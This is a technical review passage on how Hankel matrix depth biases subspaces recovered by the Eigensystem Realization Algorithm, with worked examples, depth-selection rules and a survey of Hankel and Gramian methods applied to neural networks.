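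## How Hankel depth biases the recovered subspaces

The experimenter chooses the Hankel depth, which consists of r block rows and s block columns. The rows follow the effects of a perturbation over r steps and omit any that appear later. The columns correspond to pulses that are 0 to s-1 steps old, so s limits how long a pulse has to spread through the hidden state. The singular values of H(0) therefore reflect an observability Gramian over r steps and a controllability Gramian over s steps.

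If the data are exact and the system is linear, increasing the depth does not change the eigenvalues or predictions once H(0) reaches rank d and the experimenter keeps all d variables. The direct and adjoint modes may still change, but only along hidden-state directions that have no effect on the responses, like unit 3 in the earlier example. Depth biases the result when the matrix is too small to reach rank d, when the experimenter discards nonzero singular values, or when the responses contain errors.

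### Too little depth

One example is a line of five hidden units, in which each unit passes its value to the next at every step and keeps nothing. The pulse enters unit 1 and the output is the value of unit 5. The responses are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and then zero forever.

| r = s | Units that the pulses reach | Units that affect the recorded outputs | Rank of H(0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 2 | 4, 5 | 0 |
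| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 4, 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 |
| 5 | all | all | 5 |

The rank is the number of units that appear in both lists. It is 0 at depths 1 and 2, another example of the rank staying constant before it reaches the true order.

The singular values don't reveal the error either. At depth 4 they are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the gap after the third suggests a three-variable model. But the first row of H(0) contains only zeros, so ERA's output matrix is zero and the model predicts no response, even though the data contain a response of 1. Comparing the model's predictions with the responses used to build it would expose the error.

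If a time-invariant linear network first responds q steps after a pulse, its minimal model needs at least q+1 variables, because the Hankel matrix of depth q+1 has zeros above the anti-diagonal and nonzero blocks on it. The numbers of block rows, r, and block columns, s, must also be at least q+1, however many outputs the experimenter records. For example, a network that holds information for 200 steps before its outputs respond would need at least 201 of each. A gated network can produce the same delay with a single unit by changing its dynamics when the information is used, but its responses do not form a true Hankel matrix, and ordinary ERA can give the wrong rank.

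Perturbing every hidden unit removes the need for many columns but not for many rows. With E = I, s = 1 and r = 3, the Hankel matrix for the five-unit line contains only the effects of units 3, 4 and 5. Units 1 and 2 look unobservable, although a perturbation of either one eventually reaches the output.

Missing a late response matters less if the response is small. *Nonparametric Finite Time LTI System Identification* (Sarkar, Rakhlin and Dahleh, 2019) gives the example of a chain of n units that responds to a pulse at once and repeats the response n steps later, multiplied by -a. The minimal order is n, but if na is much less than 1, a two-variable model without the repeated response is almost as good. For any input, the sum of its squared output errors is at most 4n²a² times the sum of the squared inputs. This factor is 0.0036 when n = 30 and a = 0.001.

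### Depth and the ranking of modes

Suppose that a network has one mode, with responses aλ^k for a real λ. If r = s, its Hankel matrix is a v v^T, where v = [1, λ, ..., λ^(s-1)]^T. The only nonzero singular value is |a| times the squared length of v, which for λ other than ±1 is

|a| (1 - λ^(2s)) / (1 - λ²)

At s = 10, a strong, fast-decaying mode with a = 1 and λ = 0.5 has a singular value of 1.33, while a weak, slow-decaying mode with a = 0.05 and λ = 0.99 has a singular value of 0.46. As s increases further, the fast mode's value hardly grows, while the slow mode's value approaches 2.51. The slow mode's value first exceeds the fast mode's at s = 38, when it rises from 1.318 to 1.342.

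If each mode has its own injection direction and its own output, these are exactly the singular values of the whole matrix. A one-variable model then keeps the fast mode at depth 37 but the slow mode at depth 38, and the hidden-state direction it represents turns by 90 degrees.

The change is more gradual if the modes share a pulse and an output. Suppose two hidden units decay by factors of 0.5 and 0.99 per step, and the injection and readout weights are both 1 for the fast unit and √0.05 (about 0.224) for the slow one. The responses are then 0.5^k + 0.05 × 0.99^k. This network's direct and adjoint modes are equal, so one angle describes the direction that a one-variable model keeps.

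| Depth r = s | Larger singular value | Smaller singular value | Angle from the fast unit | Decay factor of the one-variable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.48 | 0.09 | 19° | 0.552 |
| 10 | 1.52 | 0.27 | 23° | 0.573 |
| 20 | 1.59 | 0.57 | 30° | 0.624 |
| 38 | 1.78 | 0.89 | 45° | 0.747 |
| 100 | 2.37 | 1.14 | 67° | 0.914 |
| Unlimited | 2.66 | 1.19 | 72° | 0.941 |

The calculation for separate modes gives the right crossover, since the one-variable model weights the two units almost equally at depth 38. But the direction rotates smoothly instead of jumping, because the two response patterns overlap. The model never represents either unit alone, even at unlimited depth. A two-variable model recovers both units exactly at every depth from 2 up, so all the differences in the table come from discarding a variable.

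Which one-variable model is better depends on its use. The true first response is 1.05, and the true response at step 20 is 0.041. The depth-10 model predicts 1.02 and practically zero for these, and the depth-100 model predicts 0.36 and 0.059. If the experimenter adds a perturbation of size 1 at every step, the true output change settles at 7, of which the slow mode contributes 5. The depth-10 model predicts that it settles at 2.4, and the depth-100 model predicts 4.2.

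Small singular values at finite depth can therefore understate the error that truncation causes. Sarkar and colleagues cite a standard result for balanced truncation over an infinite horizon, which says that the error in the response to a sustained input at any frequency is at most twice the sum of the discarded singular values. At unlimited depth, this bound is 2.37 and the error for a constant perturbation is 2.27. Applying the formula to the depth-10 matrix would give a bound of 0.55, but the actual error is 4.6.

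The opposite mistake is to use a long horizon when the question concerns a short one. *Balanced Truncation of Linear Systems with Quadratic Outputs* (2024) notes that the states that rank highest over all time may not be the most controllable and observable within the interval of interest. An experimenter who wants to predict the next ten outputs would do better with the fast mode.

### Modes that decay slowly, persist or grow

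The ranking of slow modes depends on the depth s even when s is large. A mode reaches 90 percent of its final singular value at s = 2 if λ is 0.5, at s = 115 if λ is 0.99, and at s = 1,151 if λ is 0.999.

If λ is 1, the singular value is |a|s, which keeps growing as the matrix gets deeper, so adding depth cannot settle the ranking. For example, a network that permanently stores a perturbation with a strength of only 0.01 will have a singular value above the fast mode's 1.33 once s reaches 134.

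At an unstable fixed point, the growing modes soon dominate. A mode with λ = 1.05 and an initial strength of 0.001 passes the fast mode at s = 51. Ranking the growing modes first is right for predicting distant outputs, if the perturbation stays small enough for the linear description to hold. An experimenter who used the same ranking to study the first few steps would discard nearly everything that affects the output during those steps.

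### Different numbers of rows and columns

When r and s differ, the singular value of a single mode is

|a| √[(1 - λ^(2r)) (1 - λ^(2s))] / (1 - λ²)

Increasing only r can therefore leave the ranking unchanged. With s = 1, the fast mode's singular value approaches 1.15 as r grows, while the slow mode's never exceeds 0.35. The single block column contains the state immediately after the pulse, when the slow unit has received little of the pulse. For a fixed total r + s, each decaying mode's singular value is largest when r = s.

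With p outputs, a Hankel matrix with r block rows has rp ordinary rows, so r must be at least d/p for the matrix to reach rank d. Similarly, with m injection directions, the number of block columns s must be at least d/m. *Numerical computation and new output bounds for time-limited balanced truncation* (Pontes Duff and Kürschner, 2019) notes that finite-horizon Gramians can lack full rank when the horizon is shorter than these limits.

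For a minimal model with d state variables, d - rank(C) + 1 block rows and d - rank(E) + 1 block columns are always enough. A 20-variable model with four independent outputs needs between 5 and 17 block rows. Lim uses these sufficient counts to design vibration tests. A structure with n target modes has 2n state variables, so he places at least n independent sensors and uses n+1 block rows. With n_a actuators, he uses 2n - n_a + 1 block columns.

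In *Efficient learning of hidden state LTI state space models of unknown order* (2022), Djehiche and Mazhar assume that r and s are both at least d, and describe this as necessary and sufficient for the rank of the Hankel matrix to equal the order. The condition is always sufficient, and it is also necessary when there is one input and one output. With more inputs or outputs, Lim's count shows that fewer blocks can be enough. Djehiche and Mazhar's version of the algorithm, like Kung's, needs one extra block row. They treat the depth as a pessimistic upper limit on an unknown order.

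### Too much depth

Later responses contain less signal, but their errors need not be smaller. Suppose each measured response of the earlier network, 0.9^k + 0.5^k, has an independent error with standard deviation 0.01. At depth s, the largest singular value of the error matrix is at least the length of any of its columns, which is about 0.01√s. The smaller nonzero singular value of the exact matrix rises from 0.05 at depth 2 to 0.53 at depth 10, then levels off at 0.62. Its ratio to the column length is about 4 at depth 2, 17 at depth 10, 6 at depth 100 and 2 at depth 1,000. By this rough measure, the best depth is about 9.

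The best depth is greater for slower modes, as the best record length was in the Mini-Mast tests. When the experimenter measures a deterministic network with exact derivatives in float64, the errors are so small that the main drawback of extra depth is the added computation. With bfloat16 outputs or averages over a small sample of texts, including the late responses could make the recovered subspaces less accurate.

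An error bound by Oymak and Ozay, in the form that Djehiche and Mazhar give, shows the same compromise. Apart from logarithms, the error in the recovered matrices is at most proportional to

√s ‖H‖ / (σ_d² √L)

where L is the length of a single randomly perturbed run and σ_d is the smallest nonzero singular value of the exact Hankel matrix. (This version improves faster with L than the fourth-root bound discussed earlier.) Increasing the depth from 2 to 10 in the two-mode example raises σ_d so much that the bound becomes about 24 times smaller. Beyond depth 20, σ_d barely changes and the bound grows with √s.

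### Choosing the depth from noisy data

Sarkar and colleagues turn this compromise into a rule for choosing the depth. They consider a stable linear system with unknown order, random inputs at every step, and noise in both the state and the output. For square Hankel matrices, they split the error into two parts:

‖Ĥ_s - H_∞‖ ≤ ‖Ĥ_s - H_s‖ + ‖H_s - H_∞‖

Here Ĥ_s is the estimated matrix of depth s, H_s is the exact matrix of the same depth, and H_∞ is the exact matrix of unlimited depth. Zeros fill the missing entries of the smaller matrices. The estimation error ‖Ĥ_s - H_s‖ grows with depth because a deeper matrix has more entries to estimate from the same data. The truncation error ‖H_s - H_∞‖ shrinks as the matrix includes more of the response.

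An experimenter cannot measure the truncation error directly, so the rule compares each estimated matrix with all the larger ones. A depth s passes if, for every larger depth s' that the data allow,

‖Ĥ_s - Ĥ_s'‖ ≤ 16βR [α(s') + 2α(s)]

with α(s) = √(s (m + ps + log(L/δ)) / L)

Here β is an upper limit on how strongly the system amplifies any input, R is an upper limit on the effect of the noise relative to that of the input, and δ is the acceptable probability of failure. The right-hand side is the likely estimation error. If a larger matrix differs by less than this, its extra entries could be mostly noise. The algorithm finds the smallest depth that passes and uses the larger of that depth and log(L/δ).

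Sarkar and colleagues prove that the chosen depth grows no faster than the logarithm of L. Their limit also contains the factor 1/log(1/ρ), where ρ is the largest absolute eigenvalue, because the truncation error falls roughly as ρ^s. Halving the error takes about 7 more steps if ρ is 0.9 and about 69 if ρ is 0.99. The rule does not require knowing ρ, but β and R must be known or estimated.

In simulations of systems of order 150, when ρ was 0.6, the depth given by the rule hardly increased with more data, and setting the depth to log L worked about as well. When ρ was 0.99, the rule gave much deeper matrices and smaller errors than log L.

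For ρ = 0.9, they also compared their method with SSREGEST, a program that first fits a large model and then reduces it. With 2,000 data points, the average error was 7.70 for their method and 26.38 for SSREGEST. With 500 points, the fewest they tested, SSREGEST had the smaller error (6.21 versus 13.37), although they conclude that their method is more robust when there is little data. The noise in these tests was as strong as the input, so the chosen depths would be too cautious for a network that the experimenter can replay almost without error.

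Individual directions may be uncertain even at a well-chosen depth. The error in a singular vector depends on the error in the Hankel matrix divided by the gap to the neighbouring singular values. In the network with separate pulses and outputs for the fast and slow modes, this gap is only 0.009 at depth 38. An error slightly larger than the gap could swap the two modes in the ranking, so the direction of a one-variable model is least reliable near the depth where the ranking reverses. The two-dimensional subspace that contains both modes does not have this problem.

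They also prove a lower bound on the data any method needs. If the second singular value of a two-variable system is a small fraction ζ of the first, the number of samples needed to distinguish the system from a one-variable system grows at least as fast as 1/ζ², even if the experimenter adapts bounded inputs to earlier outputs. A direction at 1 percent of the leading singular value would therefore take about 100 times as much data to detect as one at 10 percent, whatever the Hankel depth.

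### Experience from vibration testing

Engineers have often found they need far more rows and columns than the order suggests. In *Experiences with the Eigensystem Realization Algorithm* (1998), Balden and Nurick describe striking a steel beam with a hammer and recording its motion with three accelerometers. Most of the response decayed within 25 milliseconds, or 1,000 samples.

Balden and Nurick compared a Hankel matrix with r = s = 100, which uses only the first 200 samples, with one with r = 300 and s = 1,200, which uses the first 1,500. The estimates of the high-frequency modes changed noticeably. They cite a 1995 paper by Lee Peterson, who found that most modes converge only after "massive over-specification" of the matrix. Balden and Nurick recommend the largest practical matrix, with r + s large enough to cover at least the initial decay.

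This advice conflicts with the theory less than it may seem to. Balden and Nurick averaged 25 sets of measurements, which reduced the noise in the late samples, and they had many samples per oscillation. They also kept up to 400 singular values and then rejected about 75 percent of the resulting modes as physically unusable. The extra variables probably reduced the effect of noise, as in the 1988 simulations.

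Larger matrices can also split one mode into two. The frequencies of the four lowest modes, from 401 to 3,431 hertz, were the same to the nearest hertz for every number of singular values Balden and Nurick tried. But a mode near 5,000 hertz became a pair at about 5,000 and 5,007 hertz, and another mode near 6,800 hertz also split. They included both members of each pair in their final model because they wanted to reproduce the measured response.

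A split mode in a neural network could reflect two hidden-state directions with similar eigenvalues, or nonlinear distortion of a single direction. A smaller pulse would reduce the distortion.

### Depth sweeps

An experimenter can check for these biases by recording one long set of responses and building Hankel matrices of increasing depth from it, keeping the pulse sizes, output scales and model order fixed. The next step is to compute the direct and adjoint modes at each depth and use principal angles to compare their spans across depths. Comparing the eigenvalues and predictions as well shows whether a rotation of the subspaces affects the outputs.

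Small angles between the subspaces recovered at successive depths do not prove convergence. In the fast-slow example, doubling the depth from 5 to 10 turns the leading direction by less than 4 degrees, but increasing it without limit turns the direction another 49 degrees. It is safer to keep doubling the depth until the responses have fallen to the level of their errors, and to compare each result with all the deeper ones, as the rule by Sarkar and colleagues does. Even then, a sweep can't reveal an effect that begins after the recording ends.

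Repeating the sweep at a higher order helps identify the cause of a rotation. If the one-dimensional subspace turns with depth while the two-dimensional subspace stays fixed, the rotation comes from truncation, and keeping the second variable removes it. If subspaces of every plausible order keep changing, the likely causes are measurement error, insufficient depth or time-varying dynamics.

### Discounting and time-limited Gramians

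Discounting reduces the influence of late responses without a sharp cutoff. The experimenter multiplies each Y_k by γ^k, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Since

γ^k C A^k E = C (γA)^k E

the new sequence still has an exact Hankel structure and the same minimal order. ERA recovers eigenvalues that are γ times the original ones, and dividing the recovered state matrix by γ restores them.

With γ = 0.95, the separate singular values of the fast and slow modes approach 1.29 and 0.43, so the fast mode ranks first at any depth. Discounting also makes the ranking stop changing as depth increases for permanent memories, and for growing modes with |λ| below 1/γ. It reduces late errors along with late signals. But the ranking now depends on γ instead of depth. In a very deep matrix, the slow mode ranks first only if γ exceeds about 0.991. A truncated model can also become unstable when the experimenter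 divides its state matrix by γ.

Another remedy is to choose the horizon to suit the question. Gawronski and Juang introduced time-limited Gramians for this purpose, and ERA's Gramians are already time-limited. If an experimenter wants to rank directions by their effects over the next 20 steps of pulses and outputs, r = s = 20 gives the intended ranking, and the ranking's dependence on depth is not an error.

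The depth used to fit the model can differ from the horizon used to rank its variables. An experimenter can first fit a model that keeps every variable distinguishable from error, then compute its Gramians over the chosen horizon, balance them and discard the weakest variables. In the fast-slow example, this can reduce a two-variable model from a depth-20 matrix to the one-variable model for a horizon of 100. This works only if the first model is accurate beyond the responses used to fit it.

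*Balanced truncation model order reduction in limited time intervals for large systems* (2017) defines Gramians between any two times, so the interval can start after zero. If both Gramians cover steps 5 to 9, the separate weights are about 0.001 for the fast mode and 0.217 for the slow one, so the slow mode ranks first over a horizon of only ten steps.

Pontes Duff and Kürschner tested time-limited balanced truncation on several linear systems. They reduced one system from 24,389 state variables to 60 for a horizon of 50 steps. The largest output error within the horizon was 4.6 × 10^-7, compared with 6.2 × 10^-5 for ordinary balanced truncation. But the time-limited model had an eigenvalue of absolute value 1.0008, so it was slightly unstable although the original system was stable.

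About half of their time-limited models were unstable, and accuracy worsened after the chosen interval. Pontes Duff and Kürschner report that modified methods that guarantee stability tend to lose the extra accuracy within the interval. A truncated ERA model has the same weakness because it also comes from finite-horizon Gramians. A growing mode in such a model is therefore not evidence that perturbations grow in the network.

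*An $L^2_T$-error bound for time-limited balanced truncation* (Redmann, 2019) proves an error bound for continuous-time systems based on the discarded time-limited singular values. As the time interval grows, the bound approaches the usual infinite-horizon bound. It applies only within the chosen interval, so the experimenter has to decide on a prediction horizon before using the singular values to choose the model order.

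## Evidence from Hankel and Gramian methods applied to neural networks

A brief search of arXiv found no study up to October 2026 that applies ERA to the hidden-state impulse responses of a trained neural network, though one may exist in databases the search did not cover. The evidence is therefore indirect and comes from researchers who built Hankel matrices from text, deleted weak state variables from trained layers, or ranked hidden units with Gramians.

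### Hankel matrices indexed by text

A weighted automaton is a linear model with a separate state matrix for each symbol. It gives a string of symbols x_1 x_2 ... x_k the value

f(x_1 x_2 ... x_k) = c A_(x_k) ... A_(x_2) A_(x_1) e

where e is the starting state and c is the readout. Its Hankel matrix has a column for each prefix p and a row for each suffix s, and the entry is f(ps), the value of the two strings joined together. The prefix determines the state, and the suffix determines how that state affects the value. The matrix therefore factors in the same way as H(0), and its rank cannot exceed the number of state variables. If there is only one symbol, a string is just a length and joining two strings adds their lengths, so this is the ordinary Hankel matrix of time lags.

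When there are several symbols, each symbol a has its own shifted matrix, with entries f(pas). Applying ERA's formula for the state matrix to this shifted matrix instead of H(1) gives A_a.

Indexing by strings works for some networks where indexing by time lags fails. One example is the earlier one-unit network that multiplies its state alternately by 0.9 and 0.5, whose Hankel matrix indexed by time lags had rank 2. Suppose that input token a causes the first multiplication and token b the second. With the empty string and a as prefixes, and the empty string and b as suffixes, the matrix is [1, 0.9; 0.5, 0.45], which has the correct rank of 1. The shifted matrix for a is 0.9 times this one, so the recovered multiplier is 0.9.

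Ayache and colleagues used this approach in 2018 to extract weighted automata from trained recurrent networks. In later work on approximate minimization, researchers looked for smaller automata that behave almost the same as the originals.

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, studied a similar matrix for modern language models. Each row corresponds to a history, a stretch of text, and each column to a possible continuation followed by one more token. The entry is the mean-centred logit of that token given the history and continuation. It depends only on the joined text, as in a string-indexed Hankel matrix. With 10,000 histories, 10,000 continuations and a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, the full matrix would have 10^13 entries, but they kept only the 50 most likely tokens for each continuation.

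Low-rank matrices approximated the result well in every model tested, and approximation quality followed nearly the same power law as the matrix grew. The low-rank structure was absent at the start of training and emerged early in pre-training. However, the singular values had no sharp cutoff, so the model order could not be read from a gap between them. For OLMo-7b, an open model with 7 billion parameters, they fell as a power law with an exponent of about 0.536. At that rate, the singular values do not fall to a tenth of the first until about position 73.

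In a stronger test, Golowich and colleagues predicted text that had not been used in the fit. They wrote a target prompt's row as a weighted sum of the rows of unrelated or nonsensical prompts, then used the same weights to generate a continuation of the target while running the model only on the other prompts. The continuations were coherent, and their token probabilities were closer to the model's own than those of strong baselines such as earlier training checkpoints.

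They also prove that a language model has an exactly low-rank matrix if and only if an input-switched affine network can represent it. Such a network updates a small hidden state with an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) that depends on the current token. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) builds on this result and defines logit rank as the largest rank the matrix can have over all choices of histories and continuations.

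This is good evidence that a fairly small linear summary of past text can predict much of a language model's later output. It is weaker evidence about how the hidden state responds to pulses, because a pulse can push the state anywhere, including to states that text never produces. The matrix also contains only outputs, so its factors do not show where in the network the summary is held.

### Deleting state variables from trained layers

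State-space layers with constant matrices are the closest case to ERA's usual setting, since their kernels are already sequences of Markov parameters. Balanced truncation ranks a layer's state variables by their Hankel singular values and deletes the weakest. Given exact responses and a very deep Hankel matrix, ERA would produce the same smaller layer. Two papers from October 2025 test how well networks perform after such deletions, but both compute the Gramians from the layers' weights, so they don't test the measurement of responses.

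In *Hankel Singular Value Regularization for Highly Compressible State Space Models*, Schwerdtner, Berman and Peherstorfer (2025) added the sum of the Hankel singular values to the training loss. This encourages each layer to rely on a few strong state variables. After training, they truncated every layer without retraining, keeping the same share of each layer's Hankel singular value total, so some layers ended up smaller than others.

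They trained networks with four or six state-space layers on five classification tasks. Three of the tasks present an image or a film review as one long sequence of pixels or characters. In PATH and its longer version PATH-X, the network must decide whether a line connects two points in an image. The table gives the test accuracy after they removed 80 percent of the state variables.

| Task | Sequence length | State variables per layer, before | After, on average | Accuracy with the added loss | Accuracy without it |
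|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images in grey | 1,024 | 384 | 77 | 81.37% | 21.14% |
| MNIST digits | 784 | 128 | 26 | 98.90% | 11.05% |
| IMDB reviews | up to 4,096 | 192 | 38 | 86.97% | 51.32% |
| PATH | 1,024 | 256 | 51 | 50.50% | 50.35% |
| PATH-X | 16,384 | 256 | 51 | 54.02% | 50.16% |

Guessing would score 10 percent on the first two tasks and 50 percent on the others. The added loss therefore preserved most of the accuracy on three tasks, but neither kind of network stayed accurate on the path tasks after the truncation. With 60 percent of the variables removed, the network scored 87.74 percent on PATH-X with regularization and 56.09 percent without it. On PATH, the corresponding scores were 65.94 and 60.21 percent. Schwerdtner and colleagues note that the added loss hardly changed the singular values on PATH. At 90 percent removal, accuracy was 86.40 percent on IMDB but dropped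 to 51.08 percent on CIFAR-10.

The ordinary networks are more relevant to ERA, because an experimenter will usually study a network that was not trained to be compressible. Their Hankel singular values fell slowly, and truncation ruined their accuracy. Changing the state coordinates cannot help, since it leaves the Hankel singular values the same. An experimenter will therefore probably need many state variables to model such a layer. A model of a single layer, or of a few outputs, might need fewer than these results suggest, because every layer was truncated here and the errors could accumulate across layers.

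Chahine, Rus and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models*, deleted state variables from linear recurrent units, another type of state-space layer, early in training. For most tasks they attempted four reductions in the first tenth of training. Each reduction kept the fewest variables whose Hankel singular values added up to a chosen share of the total, between 85 and 96 percent for the results below.

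| Task | Full size | Accuracy at full size | Reduced size | Accuracy when reduced in training | Accuracy when trained at the reduced size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 384 | 86.5% | 57 | 84.4% | 78.2% |
| ListOps (nested operations on lists) | 256 | 49.7% | 82 | 51.8% | 46.3% |
| AAN (matching academic papers) | 256 | 87.3% | 84 | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| IMDB | 192 | 84.7% | 95 | 82.2% | 82.7% |
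| Pathfinder | 256 | 98.3% | 35 | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| MNIST | 256 | 97.3% | 13 | 95.9% | 92.6% |

The sizes are averages over layers, and the accuracies are means of the best three of five runs. Starting large and shrinking clearly helped on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. On AAN, IMDB and Pathfinder, a network that was small from the start did at least as well. The ListOps result is hard to interpret because the accuracy of the reduced networks varied between 47.1 and 51.8 percent with no clear relation to their size.

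The Pathfinder row also shows that the order of a trained layer need not match the order the task requires. A network with 35 state variables per layer solved the task almost perfectly. Yet on PATH, which uses the same kind of image, the regularized networks of Schwerdtner and colleagues did poorly when truncated from 256 variables to about 102, apparently because their solution was spread over many variables. If ERA finds 100 variables in a network, that result describes only that network, and another might do the same task with far fewer.

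Chahine and colleagues also tracked the Hankel singular values during training. They proved that each weight update can change a singular value by no more than the largest absolute eigenvalue of the change in a certain matrix built from the two Gramians. In a layer with eight state variables trained on MNIST, the ranking of the variables rarely changed after a short initial period, and weak variables seldom became important. This is encouraging for ERA because it suggests that a little further training might not completely change the ranking. They observed this stability in experiments but did not prove it.

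The papers report different results with regularization. When Chahine and colleagues added the singular values to the loss on MNIST, training took about 17 times as long, and the full-size network scored 95.9 percent instead of 97.3 percent. Schwerdtner and colleagues reached 98.90 percent with about 26 variables per layer and developed a faster way to compute the Gramians. The layer types and training settings differ too much to compare the results directly.

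### Turning long convolutions into recurrences

Some sequence models have no hidden state and store their pulse response directly as a long convolution filter. Converting the filter to a recurrence with the same response is the realization problem that ERA solves. *Laughing Hyena Distillery* (2023) examines this conversion and the Hankel singular values of large pretrained convolution models.

The paper also compresses H3, which has two kinds of state-space layers. Diagonal layers let each state variable decay at its own rate, and the paper compresses them by keeping selected modes. Shift layers store recent inputs in a row of slots and move them one slot at each step. All their eigenvalues are zero, so there are no decay rates to choose from, and the paper uses balanced truncation instead.

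Truncation can work on a shift layer, as a small example shows. Suppose the layer has four slots with readout weights 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Its exact order is 4 because the response stops abruptly after the fourth step, but the largest singular value of its Hankel matrix is about 1.32 and the other three are below 0.1. A single variable that halves at every step matches the first four responses exactly and differs only in the small tail that follows.

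### Hankel singular values as a design target

Engineers can design a network to have particular Hankel singular values, but their success does not show that ERA can explain a network that someone else has trained. Schwerdtner and colleagues, for example, added a loss that makes the singular values fall quickly. Chahine and colleagues cite 2024 work by Yu and others with the opposite aim, which chooses the initial weights so that the singular values do not fall quickly.

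Both aims are reasonable, since slowly falling singular values let a layer use its whole state and quickly falling ones reduce the computation needed to run it. But the singular values of a trained layer therefore partly reflect its initial weights and its training loss. Before attributing a low order to the task, an experimenter should compare networks that started from different initial weights.

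### Gramians as measures of importance

Researchers have also used Gramians to identify which parts of an existing network matter. In *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability–Observability Tests* (July 2026), Hamadouche and Hussain treated the layers of a feedforward network as successive time steps. They used the covariance of each layer's activations over a dataset in place of the controllability Gramian, and measured observability with the gradients of the logits. Combining the two gave each layer a rank, the estimated number of directions that the data excite and the output responds to. They then trained a new network with these ranks as its layer widths.

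For MNIST, the total width of the four hidden layers fell from 1,024 to 277 and accuracy fell from 96.60 to 95.45 percent. For CIFAR-10, the total width fell from 4,608 to 1,339 and the number of parameters from 9.97 million to 1.69 million, while accuracy barely changed (54.45 and 54.44 percent). These results support using the ranks as a guide to layer widths, but they do not test the directions, because the new network learns its own. Hamadouche and Hussain cite earlier research in which pruned designs trained from scratch sometimes did as well as networks that kept the old weights.

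*From Black-Box to White-Box* measures the importance of individual neurons. It joins all the hidden activations of a feedforward network into one state vector and linearizes the network around one input. In the linearized model, B is the sensitivity of the hidden neurons to the input, and C is the sensitivity of the output to the last hidden layer. The paper treats the network as static and sets A = 0, so the Gramians are B B^T and C^T C. It computes each neuron's importance from that neuron's entries in the eigenvectors of the Gramians' product, weighted by the Hankel singular values.

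Setting A = 0 removes the connections between hidden layers from the model. Neurons in the first hidden layer then have zero observability, although in the real network they affect the output through the second layer. Yet the neuron with the highest importance score is in the first layer in the paper's smallest example, which has one input, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and one output. With one input, the only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue points along B, so the scores compare neurons only by how strongly the input excites them. In the terms used earlier, the scores reflect a direct mode without its adjoint mode.

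The paper gives all of this network's weights, so we can calculate the effect of an intervention. The two neurons in the first layer score 0.191 and 0.020, a ratio of almost ten. But to first order, a unit pulse in the first neuron changes the output by 0.27, and the same pulse in the second changes it by -0.37. Weighted by how strongly the input excites each neuron, their contributions to the output change are 0.20 and 0.09. Restoring the connection between the layers as a nonzero A would give the first layer its proper observability.

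The other example has two inputs, two outputs and two hidden layers of three neurons. Its leading Hankel singular value is 0.198 at one input and 0.060 at another, where many neurons are close to saturation. The linear description therefore changes considerably with the operating point. The paper doesn't check its rankings with ablation or any other intervention.

Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model*, applied a related idea to three Mamba models, one with 130 million parameters and two with 2.8 billion. Their influence score for the token at step k adds up the sizes of its effects on all outputs of a layer from that step on:

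Σ_j ‖C_j A_j A_(j-1) ... A_(k+1) B_k‖

Each term is a two-index response that uses the token's own input matrix B_k as the injection matrix, with the layer's parameters fixed at their values for the actual text.

The average score rose with model size. For reasoning prompts it was 127 in the small model and 214 and 292 in the two larger ones. Scores in the last third of the layers were 6 to 11 times higher than in the first third. Prompts with the key information at the end scored higher than prompts that began with it (282 against 254 in one of the larger models). Mabrok and Zafari advise users to put important instructions last.

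Comparing raw scores between models or layers is risky because the scale is arbitrary. Doubling a layer's readout and direct term and halving the weights that follow leaves the network's output unchanged but doubles the layer's score. The printed algorithm also takes the absolute value of every entry before adding, so two effects that cancel in the output both add to the score. It also uses the raw matrix B without multiplying by the step size Δ, so a token that barely affects the layer's state because Δ is small can still receive a high score.

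The paper is also inconsistent about how many models give content words more influence than function words such as "the". The abstract says only one does, but the results section reports it for all three.

Mabrok and Zafari edited prompts by adding typing errors, replacing words with synonyms and changing the word order. Typing errors raised the small model's score by 6.2 percent, while the edits lowered one larger model's score by 2 to 7 percent. They interpret the decrease as robustness. However, they measured only how the edits changed the score, so these tests do not show whether high-scoring tokens change the output more. They also did not intervene on the hidden state.

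### A protocol for testing ERA on hidden states

The missing experiment is feasible and should start with a network whose matrices are known. One choice is a linear network with 50 hidden units, in which pulses reach 20 directions of the hidden state, 20 directions affect the output, and ten do both. A random rotation of the hidden state then mixes these directions across the units. ERA should find ten nonzero singular values and the correct ten eigenvalues, and its adjoint modes should give the right model state for any perturbation the pulses can produce.

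The score should cover only what the experiment could reveal. *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* (2026) gives a precedent, testing identification methods on random linear systems with ten state variables, using 80 steps of data and several noise levels. Errors within the part of the state space that the experiment excites were consistently lower than errors over the full state. When that part was small, the error over the full state was large for every method.

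*Echo State Networks as State-Space Models* (2025) offers a starting point for choosing the depth. It analyses echo state networks, which are recurrent networks where only the readout is trained, using a linear substitute with known matrices. It suggests truncating Gramians after about 5/(1-ρ) steps, where ρ is the largest eigenvalue magnitude. For ρ = 0.99 this is 500 steps, by which time the slowest mode has shrunk to 0.7 percent of its initial size.

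The next test could use trained state-space layers, because the correct singular values can also be computed from their weights. It could compare networks trained with and without the loss of Schwerdtner and colleagues. Using only pulse responses, ERA should find singular values that fall quickly in the network trained with the loss and slowly in the one trained without it.

**Held-out pulses.** Once the procedure works on known systems, the experimenter can move to a nonlinear recurrent network at a fixed point. The pulse size, depth and model order should be settled before the test. A simple measure of error is

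Σ_k |predicted response - measured response|² / Σ_k |measured response|²

which is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 for a model that always predicts no change. The test data should include later steps than those in the Hankel matrix, pulses at other times, and finite pulses in new combinations of the columns of E. New combinations are not a real test with exact derivatives, because the response is then automatically the same combination of responses that ERA has already used.

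The experimenter then scales each hidden unit by its typical variation, to keep the comparison fair, and adds perturbations of equal norm inside and outside the recovered subspace. Those inside are combinations of the adjoint modes, and those outside are perpendicular to all of them. The model predicts that the outside perturbations will not change the output.

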